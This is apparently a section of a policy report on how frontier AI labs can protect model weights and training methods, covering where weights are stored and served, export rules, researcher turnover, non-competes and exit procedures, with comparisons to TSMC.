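| Where the lab trains models | Training code, data and every saved copy of the weights | At home |
| Where it stores weights | A complete model | A few sites; abroad only after release and an inspection |
| Where it answers requests from | Finished weights and the software that runs them | The newest model from home, older ones from abroad |

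Labs already have research staff abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Europe and Asia. Requiring all sensitive research to happen in San Francisco would be absurd for DeepMind and expensive for the others, but a lab can avoid spreading one secret over several offices. If all 14 people who know Larch, the invented data-ordering method, work in one building, they can discuss it in person. Having three of them in Zurich would require video calls, shared documents and a second secure room, each of which is another way for Larch to leak.

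Training should be the last work a lab moves abroad. A foreign site that trains a model needs the methods, the data and every intermediate copy of the weights, which is much more than a site needs to run the finished model. A lab short of electricity at home would do better to send customers' requests abroad and free its domestic machines for training.

Labs face considerable pressure to build abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The UAE's national security adviser chaired G42, the Emirati company building it. Even if no one intends to take a model, a lab in this position has to ask what the host government could demand, and whether the lab's technical protections would hold if the host stopped cooperating. Encryption in use, which keeps weights hidden from the machine's own administrator,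 matters more abroad than at home.

A common argument for foreign data centres is speed, and for language models it is mostly weak. A signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the round trip between Tokyo and Oregon, 8,000 kilometres apart, takes at least

2 × 8,000 / 200,000 = 0.08 seconds

A user who waits ten seconds for an answer won't notice the added network delay. An agent that makes 200 requests one after another would lose 16 seconds, which might matter for some jobs, and even a fraction of a second matters for a voice assistant. The better reasons for serving from abroad are a shortage of power at home and customers, such as banks and health services, that have to keep their data in their own country.

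### American export rules

Labs seem to face no general requirement to get a licence before exporting model weights. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted models with openly available weights, and an exception would have covered most transfers to companies based in 18 allied countries.

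Rowan, the invented model with a trillion parameters, shows where the line fell. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training data, so Rowan would have crossed the threshold at

10²⁶ / (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 17 trillion tokens

That is an ordinary amount of data for a leading model, so the rule would soon have applied to most closed frontier models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. No general control on weights appears to have replaced it.

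The government now has more influence through chips. It requires licences to send advanced AI chips to many countries and can attach security conditions to the licences. In November 2025, it allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. A lab that puts its weights in a data centre with these chips benefits from those conditions, but they were written for the chips, so a host could account for every processor and still let somebody copy the model.

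Older rules against helping weapons programmes and sanctioned countries still apply. American export law also generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. If Congress or the department controlled training methods, a lab might need licences to share them with some of its own researchers in California.

For now, the lab largely decides for itself where to put the weights. TSMC is in a similar position, except that its government can refuse approval.

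### Why a two-release lag would not work

A direct copy of N-2 would let overseas customers use only models two releases old. In chipmaking, two generations take five to six years. TSMC started 3-nanometre production in late 2022 and 2-nanometre production in late 2025, and it plans 1.4 nanometres for 2028. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. At that pace, two releases take about ten months.

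A ten-month delay would still annoy foreign customers. Suppose a lab earns $20 billion a year, half of it abroad, and 30% of the overseas business moves to a rival that offers its newest model everywhere. The lab loses $3 billion a year. In return, a thief who breaks into a foreign data centre gets a model that is ten months old. At the average pace RAND cites, ten months of improvement in methods is equivalent to a 2.4-fold increase in computing power, so the thief would be noticeably behind. But the advantage lasts only until the next theft, and the thief could also attack the home sites, where the new model is.

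A lab that imposed such a lag would also be misreading the chip rule. N-2 limits only where TSMC builds the factory, so an American company can order 2-nanometre chips from a factory in Taiwan as soon as a Taiwanese company can. The equivalent for a lab is to limit where the weights are kept and let overseas customers use the newest model over the network from the first day. That costs far less than $3 billion, although the lab needs enough computers at home to serve everyone.

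It also leaves distillation untouched, since a rival in another country can collect answers whichever data centre they come from.

### Keeping unreleased models at a few sites

The nearest thing a lab has to TSMC's next node is a model it hasn't released yet. Nobody outside needs it, so keeping it at home costs no sales. It is also usually the best model the lab has, and a thief who took it would be ahead of every paying customer. A lab could therefore tie location to the stage a model has reached. For Rowan the schedule might be:

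| Stage | Where the weights are | Who can use Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Two guarded sites at home | Staff in any office and outside evaluators, through software that returns only answers |
| First three months after release | The same two sites and inspected data centres at home | Customers everywhere the lab does business |
| After three months | Also foreign data centres that have passed an inspection | The same customers, with local processing for those who need it |
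| After a clearly better model comes out | Also ordinary cloud hosts under contract | The same customers |

The lab uses the three months to test the foreign sites and to find out whether it missed a dangerous ability in Rowan before release. It shouldn't send a model abroad just because the time is up. If a site in Frankfurt fails its inspection, the lab keeps Rowan out of that site, even if the next model is already on sale. If a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, the lab may never want to send it abroad.

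The arrangement has drawbacks. The lab must reserve home computing for each launch, when demand is highest, and during those weeks its foreign machines run the older model. Customers that require local processing wait three months. Some will go elsewhere, and the lab should expect its sales staff to raise this concern. Researchers abroad can only send Rowan questions, so they can't examine its internal workings. An overseas interpretability team (researchers who study what happens inside a model) would have to travel to the home site or run its experiments through a controlled connection to it.

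A policy of keeping the leading work at home is most likely to fail through exceptions. For example, a launch goes better than expected, the home data centres fill up, and someone copies Rowan to a foreign site for a weekend, but the copy is still there six months later. The lab can guard against this by giving every temporary copy an expiry date, after which the key server stops issuing keys for it. Another bad sign is a foreign office whose engineers automatically download the whole training codebase each morning, since the methods have then gone abroad regardless of the policy on weights.

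### Foreign talent, remote attacks and a single target

Much of the best AI talent is foreign-born or lives abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. A lab that limited its leading work to citizens would lose many of its best people, and they would take what they know to its rivals. N-2 doesn't support such a policy, because it applies to factories, not to engineers' citizenship. Keeping the work in the country is not much of a safeguard either. Linwei Ding copied Google's files while working for the company in the United States.

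People who live abroad and won't move are a harder case. TSMC has the opposite problem, which is too few workers at home. Wu told legislators that Taiwan's roughly 5,000 master's and doctoral graduates a year in semiconductor-related fields are not enough, and the premier said Taiwan could not staff all the foreign factories itself. TSMC has to train foreigners to run its older nodes, while a lab that closed its London office would lose people who invent new methods. For most labs, that loss would be worse than the risk of keeping the office open, so the better course is to bring the office up to the home office's security level. At RAND's level 5, which rules out remote work, a lab would have to ask a few people to relocate, and some would refuse.

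An attacker in another country can reach a server in Oregon over the internet about as easily as one in Frankfurt, so location is a poor substitute for protections on the weights file. Location does affect who can walk up to the machine, which courts can order the host to open it, and how many separate sites the security team has to watch. A lab with a small security team may gain more from watching two sites instead of twenty than from keeping those sites in its home country.

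Keeping everything in a few places also gives an attacker a clear target and makes an accident more serious. A fire, a power failure or an act of sabotage at the only site could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Taiwan has this problem on a national scale. But theft and loss respond differently to the number of sites. A thief needs to succeed at only one, whereas the lab loses the model only if every site fails. If each site has a 2% chance of theft in a year and a 3% chance of destruction, and the sites are independent, then with *n* sites

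chance of theft = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

chance of total loss = 0.03ⁿ

| Sites | Theft | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.003% |
| 20 | 33% | Effectively zero |

The percentages are guesses, and a flaw in software that all the sites share would make thefts less independent than the formula assumes. Still, the second site removes nearly all the risk of losing the model, and every site after that mostly adds risk of theft. A lab that wants a third copy as a backup can encrypt it, store it offline and keep the key somewhere else, so that a thief would have to break into two places to use it.

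A lab that keeps all its best models in one country gives that country's government much more power over it, even if the models are split between two buildings. Lee warns that under rules like Taiwan's, companies in strategic industries may become instruments of state policy. Customers in other countries may also reasonably worry about losing access. A lab could reduce that worry by putting its second guarded site in a closely allied country, but it would then have to satisfy two governments.

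## Managing staff who leave for rivals

A lab can keep its weights under guard, but employees who know its training methods can leave for a rival. Chipmakers also lose engineers this way, and they have several tools to slow these moves or limit the damage. AI labs can copy only some of these tools, because their staff leave more often and many work in California, which voids most of the contracts chipmakers rely on.

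### How often people leave

TSMC reports turnover of 2.9% for 2025, down from 3.5% the year before, and says its average employee has worked there for almost nine years. Frontier labs don't publish a comparable figure. The best-known substitute comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, which found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. SignalFire took its data from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may be slow to update. It also uses the platform behind the figures to help the startups it invests in recruit, so its report is also advertising.

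If people leave at a constant rate, the share leaving each year is

1 − √(two-year retention)

which is about 11% for Anthropic and 18% for OpenAI. The table applies these rates to people who know a secret, including the 14 who know Larch, the invented data-ordering method.

| | TSMC | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share leaving in a year | 2.9% | 11% | 18% |
| Expected leavers among 50 people | 1 or 2 | 5 | 9 |
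| Chance that none of 5 people leaves | 86% | 57% | 37% |
| Chance that none of Larch's 14 leaves | 66% | 21% | 6% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. SignalFire followed people through their first two years, when they are more likely to quit, while TSMC's rate includes people who have been there for decades. The calculation also assumes that people leave independently, but they often go in groups. In August 2026 four of DeepMind's most senior researchers and engineers, including its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left together to start a company.

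Zeki Data's figures, which Nolan reported that month, are newer and cover only research and advanced-engineering staff, 20,900 of them at ten companies. Zeki found that Anthropic hired 22 people in 2025 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. These ratios depend on growth as well as loyalty, because a lab that doubles in size will have a high ratio even if plenty of people quit. If headcount grows by a share *g* in a year and the lab makes *r* hires for every exit, then

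exits / headcount at the start of the year = *g* / (*r* − 1)

Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%, which gives exit rates of about 7% and 21%. These exit rates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios are for 2025 alone. Zeki also relied on public information and may have undercounted. Still, in both datasets OpenAI loses people faster than Anthropic, and both labs lose them faster than TSMC.

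Departures from one DeepMind team can be tracked over a longer period. DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have since left the company. Over five years, that is also about 11% a year.

Most people who leave take no files and keep their promises, but many join the companies where their knowledge is worth most. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

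### What chipmakers do about it

The chip industry's main contract for managing departures is the non-compete, which bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. Some employers instead use garden leave, during which the person is still paid but doesn't work or join a rival. Both are meant to give the person's knowledge time to go out of date.

Courts can be too slow for noncompete agreements to work. In 2022 a researcher left SK hynix, the South Korean memory maker, after promising not to join a rival for two years, and then went to Micron in the United States. A Seoul court ordered him to stop in early 2024, when only about five months of the two years remained, and set a penalty of 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day he disobeyed.

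Liang Mong-song, a research director at TSMC, left in 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued over its trade secrets, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order barring him from working for Samsung until the end of that year, even though his non-compete had expired before he joined. But Samsung had already started mass-producing 14-nanometre chips, the generation that TSMC most feared he would help with.

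Employers can also pay people to stay. TSMC requires its chairman and chief executive to own shares worth 18 times their base salary, and its officers in Taiwan to own shares worth nine times theirs. They have three years to reach that level and must then hold the shares for as long as they work there. In 2025 TSMC added an annual long-term bonus plan. These schemes make it more expensive for a rival to recruit an executive, but the shareholding rule ends when the executive leaves.

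Labs spend far more per person. OpenAI has reportedly offered retention bonuses of over $2 million, plus equity of $20 million or more, to people considering joining a startup founded by its former chief scientist (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Even without the equity, such bonuses would be a poor way to protect Larch. Paying 14 people $2 million each would cost $28 million, more than the roughly $20 million the method would save a rival on a large training run. Retention pay makes more sense for the few people who know many methods, such as the twelve planners in the earlier example who could read every compartment.

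### Taiwan's limits on non-competes

Taiwan allows non-competes but limits them. Under Article 9-1 of its Labor Standards Act, the employer must have a legitimate interest to protect, and the employee's job must give access to its trade secrets. The period, region, activities and employers covered must all be reasonable, and the restriction can't last more than two years. The employer must also pay compensation, which the regulations set at no less than half the person's average monthly wage for each month of the restriction. Wages paid before the person left don't count towards it.

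TIPLO (2024) describes a ruling that a non-compete is void if it doesn't clearly specify the region, the activities and the employers it covers. If a court is satisfied on these points, it can restrain a former employee before a full trial. In October 2020, Taiwan's High Court barred a former employee of the electric-scooter maker Gogoro from working for one named company until June 2021. It also barred him and another former employee from luring away their old colleagues (臺灣高等法院, 2020).

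These rules may not protect top executives, because Taiwanese courts often treat them as appointed managers rather than employees under the labour law. A court would then judge their non-competes under general contract principles.

### TSMC's suit against Lo Wei-jen

That question could matter for Lo Wei-jen, a former TSMC senior vice president who helped bring the company's 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre processes into mass production. He spent 18 years at Intel before joining TSMC in 2004. He retired from TSMC in July 2025 and was back at Intel by late October.

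According to TrendForce's *TSMC Sues Ex-SVP Lo Over Undisclosed Intel Move* (2025), TSMC sued Lo, a former senior vice president, on 25 November for breaking his non-compete and misappropriating trade secrets, after nearly a month of rumours that he had taken documents on its newest processes. Lee and Blanchard's *Taiwan Raids Home of Executive in TSMC-Intel Dispute* reported that TSMC itself said only that there was "a high probability" Lo would use, leak or transfer its secrets.

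TSMC had taken some precautions. More than a year before he retired, it moved him from research to a strategy role. But TSMC alleges in its suit that he kept seeking information about advanced processes, according to techsoda's *TSMC Sues Former Senior VP Over Alleged Trade Secret Risk*. If so, the move didn't stop people from answering his questions. TSMC's general counsel also interviewed him before he left and reminded him of his non-compete. According to TSMC, he said he was going to an academic institution. All About Industries reports that TSMC accuses him of deceiving it about his reasons for leaving.

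An exit interview produces a dated record of what the person said, even though it can't force them to tell the truth. TSMC could also react quickly to the news that Lo was at Intel. According to TrendForce, it changed the codenames of its advanced-process projects and told suppliers not to give him confidential information.

Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told employees that the company saw "no merit to the allegations" and that it strictly prohibits the use of other companies' confidential information. Intel also called movement between companies a "healthy part of our industry".

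Prosecutors searched Lo's homes in Hsinchu and Taipei for computers and storage devices. On 23 February 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (智慧財產及商業法院) allowed TSMC to freeze up to NT$750 million (about $24 million) of his assets if it put up NT$250 million as security (*115年度民聲字第12號*, 2026). The freeze keeps money available in case TSMC wins, and the security is there to compensate Lo if TSMC loses. The order is not a finding that Lo is liable. The criminal investigation was still under way in mid-July, according to Zafar's *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel* (2026). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the secrets or the non-compete.

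The case has already harmed Lo considerably, whatever he did, and it may discourage other executives from leaving for rivals, but he remains at Intel. 章 notes that Taiwan wrote its tougher secrecy laws with mainland China in mind, yet the two prominent cases of 2025 involved a Japanese partner and an American competitor. Taiwanese courts have less power over someone who lives and works in the United States.

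### California and Britain

A lab in San Francisco can't use non-competes to stop employees from joining rivals. California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that stops a person from practising a lawful profession or trade, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court refused to make an exception for narrow restrictions on employees. Since 2024 the ban has applied no matter where the employee signed the contract, and an employee can sue an employer that tries to enforce a non-compete.

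People in California can therefore change labs quickly. In July 2026 Lilian Weng said she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, a startup she co-founded, and within days The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

Labs can't keep staff by agreeing not to recruit from one another. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe had such agreements, and in 2015 they paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their employees. A lab in California can pay people to stay, but if they join a rival, it can't take back pay they have already earned. It can also ask for notice and keep paying someone who agrees to stay for a few months on less sensitive work. It can't make that person wait before joining a rival, and a compulsory notice period long enough to work like a non-compete might be void.

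British courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. Nolan notes that DeepMind has reportedly used non-competes to keep some AI researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months while paying their normal salaries. Google has said it uses such clauses selectively. The British government consulted in late 2025 on limiting or banning non-competes, so labs in London shouldn't count on keeping them.

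DeepMind's two-year retention is 78%, slightly below Anthropic's 80%, so non-competes have evidently not made its staff unusually likely to stay. The comparison is crude because DeepMind also employs many people in California, where non-competes don't apply.

### What a delay buys

Garden leave doesn't erase anyone's memory, but it gives the rest of the field time to catch up. Suppose a researcher knows a method that halves the computing power needed to train a model. If general progress halves that requirement every *h* months, and the researcher waits *d* months before starting at a rival, the method's remaining advantage is

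2 / 2^(*d*/*h*)

RAND cites an estimate that *h* was eight months for 2012 to 2023. In a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that the annual improvement had risen to about fourfold, which would make *h* six months.

| Delay | Advantage left if progress halves computing needs every 8 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
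| 3 months | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.2 times | None |
| 12 months | None | None |

So six months of garden leave offsets three-quarters of the lead, measured in months of progress, at the older pace and all of it at the newer pace. Five weeks would be enough for Larch, which saves only 10%.

This calculation holds only if the rival keeps up with average progress while the researcher waits, the researcher learns nothing new and tells the rival nothing, and, most importantly, the field's new methods replace the secret one. If the new methods can be combined with it, the rival still halves its computing costs when the researcher arrives, and the lab has gained only six months of exclusive use.

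Garden leave can still be good value. If Larch's 14 experts each earn $1 million a year and leave at DeepMind's rate, the lab will lose one or two a year, and paying each for six months will cost about $800,000 a year. Garden leave may hurt the researchers more than the lab, because a year away from a fast-moving field makes their general knowledge out of date as well as the secrets.

### Where a worker's skill ends

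A lab without non-competes has to rely on trade-secret law, which protects the employer's secrets but lets workers keep their general skill and experience. Even a memorised fact can be a secret, so courts look at how specific the information is, whether competent people elsewhere know it, and whether the employer treated it as secret. In *Faccenda Chicken v. Fowler* (1986), a dispute over a poultry company's sales information, the English Court of Appeal held that employees must keep ordinary confidential information to themselves while employed, but that after they leave, the general duty covers only trade secrets and information of similar sensitivity.

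For a researcher who worked on Larch, the results might look like this:

| What the researcher knows | Skill or secret? |
|---|---|
| How to tell early that a training run is failing | Skill, if people at other labs learn the same signs |
| Larch's rule for scoring documents, and its settings | Secret |
| That changing the order of the data is worth trying | Hard to say; it depends on what the field already knew |
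| That three other orders don't work | Possibly a secret, but one the researcher can hardly avoid using |

The last row, knowledge of failed experiments, is the most awkward for AI. The law can protect this knowledge, but no judge would expect a researcher to repeat the experiments at a new employer to show good faith. Experienced researchers are valuable partly because they have a sense of what will fail, and much of that sense comes from experiments that a previous employer paid for.

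Some American courts have responded to this by assuming that a person who takes a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a manager out of a rival's job for several months on that basis. California's courts reject this assumption. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also bars judges from restricting someone's new job merely because of what the person knows, and requires evidence of a threat to misuse it. TSMC's claim that Lo would probably use its secrets might not succeed in California without evidence of what he took or disclosed.

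### xAI against Li and OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI has tested these limits in two lawsuits. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had admitted taking secrets about its Grok models. According to the complaint, he had sold about $7 million of xAI stock shortly before. A federal court soon barred him temporarily from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order shows that a California employer can still quickly get a court to limit someone's work if it can point to copied files. Li denies wrongdoing, and the case was still active in June 2026.

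In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff to get xAI's trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026. She found that xAI had alleged no misconduct by OpenAI, only that eight employees had left to join it at about the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

xAI asked for six more months to strengthen its claims, failed to get them and filed an amended complaint in March. The new version concentrated on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI had wanted to learn about reinforcement learning, a way of training models through rewards, because its own model was behind on complex reasoning.

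Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without letting xAI amend it. She wrote that asking candidates about past projects was routine in hiring and that treating it as theft could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI encouraged Li to reveal secrets, or even that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). OpenAI said that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

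The rulings don't protect every interview. Lin decided that xAI hadn't alleged enough, and a company with evidence of pointed questions might do better. The next test may be Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and that Apple accuses it of using Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. Asking candidates what they worked on is much safer than asking about a project by its internal codename.

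### What research says about mobility

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers carried ideas from firm to firm. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested part of this in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006) and found that college-educated men in the Valley's computer industry changed employers about 40% more often than the average for the cities in the study. Computer workers elsewhere in California also changed employers often, which fits Gilson's explanation, but workers in the state's other industries didn't, so the law can't be the whole reason.

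Changes in the law provide better evidence of how non-competes affect mobility. Michigan legalised them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old statute. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that its inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in states that kept their bans. The effect was larger for specialists, who resemble AI researchers more than the average inventor does. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) found that when Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, their mobility rose by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%.

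Non-competes also seem to reduce innovation overall. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) studied changes in American state law and found that making non-competes easier to enforce led to 16% to 19% fewer patents over the following ten years. Patents are an imperfect measure for labs, which keep most of their methods secret. A company that can't hold on to its staff may also file more patents just because its secrets are harder to keep. Jessica Jeffers, however, found that established companies in knowledge-intensive industries invested more when non-competes became easier to enforce, although fewer new companies were founded.

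Almeida and Kogut (1999) used patents to follow the careers of chip inventors and found that knowledge stayed within a region largely because engineers moved between its companies. In *More Stars Stay, But the Brightest Ones Still Leave* (2015), Ganco, Ziedonis and Agarwal found that inventors were less likely to leave American chip companies known for enforcing their patents aggressively, though this reputation had the least effect on the most productive inventors. An AI lab that sues often may therefore keep more of its researchers but still lose its best ones.

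This research suggests that moves between labs are good for the field and for the people who move, even when they hurt the lab that loses staff. That is a reason not to copy Taiwan's law in California. But a lab can still lose its best method to a rival when an employee leaves, so it needs a careful exit procedure.

### Leaving one lab and joining another

Suppose Ines, one of the 14 people who know Larch, leaves a lab in San Francisco for a competitor across town. Both labs want her to use her skills in the new job without revealing the secrets. The procedure below draws partly on the checklist in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, three lawyers at the firm Fenwick.

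| Stage | The lab she is leaving | The lab she is joining |
|---|---|---|
| Before she resigns | Keeps a live list of the methods she can read | Tells her in writing not to reveal secrets in interviews |
| When she gives notice | Ends her access to secret methods the same day and keeps paying her | Gets her written promise to bring no files |
| Before her last day | Preserves her work computer and reviews a year of logs | Compares her new job with her old one |
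| On the day she moves | Interviews her, collects devices and explains what remains secret | Repeats the rules to her and her new manager |
| For the next six months | Changes codenames and passwords and watches for signs of a leak | Keeps her off closely overlapping work |

The old lab should end her access quickly but politely, since most people who resign have done nothing wrong. It also has to find anything still running under her name. A coding agent with her permissions can keep reading files after her login stops working, and it may have notes on Larch from earlier tasks.

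The log review should cover reading as well as copying and go back at least a year, since Linwei Ding's uploads from Google lasted about eleven months. Counihan and colleagues also advise closer monitoring of valuable employees who are selling equity or interviewing elsewhere. Selling shares is a weak signal at a lab that regularly lets staff sell them, and a lab that tries to find out who is interviewing elsewhere may drive away some people who would have stayed.

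In the exit interview, the lab can ask a departing employee where she is going, but she doesn't have to answer. The lab should give her a list, by codename, of the secret projects she worked on and offer to discuss anything she is unsure about. If she asks whether she may use her general experience with training data, the lab should say yes. A vague warning that everything she learned is confidential would be wrong, and she would probably ignore it.

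Counihan and colleagues recommend a sworn statement from the departing employee that she has returned everything. The lab can ask for one, but it shouldn't threaten her vested shares if she declines. OpenAI made that threat in its exit documents to people who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, until the practice came to light in 2024. The statement should also say that she may still report dangers to the authorities. It must not include a non-compete or imply that she needs permission to take the new job.

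After she leaves, the lab should change Larch's codename, as TSMC reportedly did with its process names after Lo left. If a rival's recruiter later uses the old name, the lab will know that somebody has talked. The registry entry should record her departure date and a shorter estimate of how long the method will stay secret. If the logs show copying, the lab should preserve the evidence and go to court within days, because a judge can do much more before the files spread.

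The new lab has just as much reason to be careful, as the fine on Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit showed. Its interviewers should give Ines an invented problem or ask about her published papers. They can ask in general terms what she worked on, but they should stop her if she starts giving unpublished settings. A lawyer should keep any slides that contain those settings away from the research team. If she finds old files at home, she should tell her former employer and return them, because deleting them quietly could look like destroying evidence.

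For her first six months, the new lab could put her on evaluation or model design instead of data ordering. This resembles garden leave, except that she is working and the new employer chooses the restriction, so she can still change jobs. During that time, the lab would lose the use of some of the expertise it hired her for. If the lab was already experimenting with data order, it should save dated records of that work before she arrives, because it may later have to prove that it found something like Larch on its own.

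The paperwork is manageable. In a group of 200 researchers, the rates of 11% and 18% mean about 21 to 36 exits a year. At 15 hours per exit, the work takes 315 to 540 hours, or roughly two to four months of one person's time. The procedure is failing if accounts stay open after people leave, if interviewers can't say what they are forbidden to ask, or if the lab keeps learning from the news where its researchers have gone. The lab should also ask where a method came from if a new hire reproduces a rival's unpublished work within weeks and without failed experiments.
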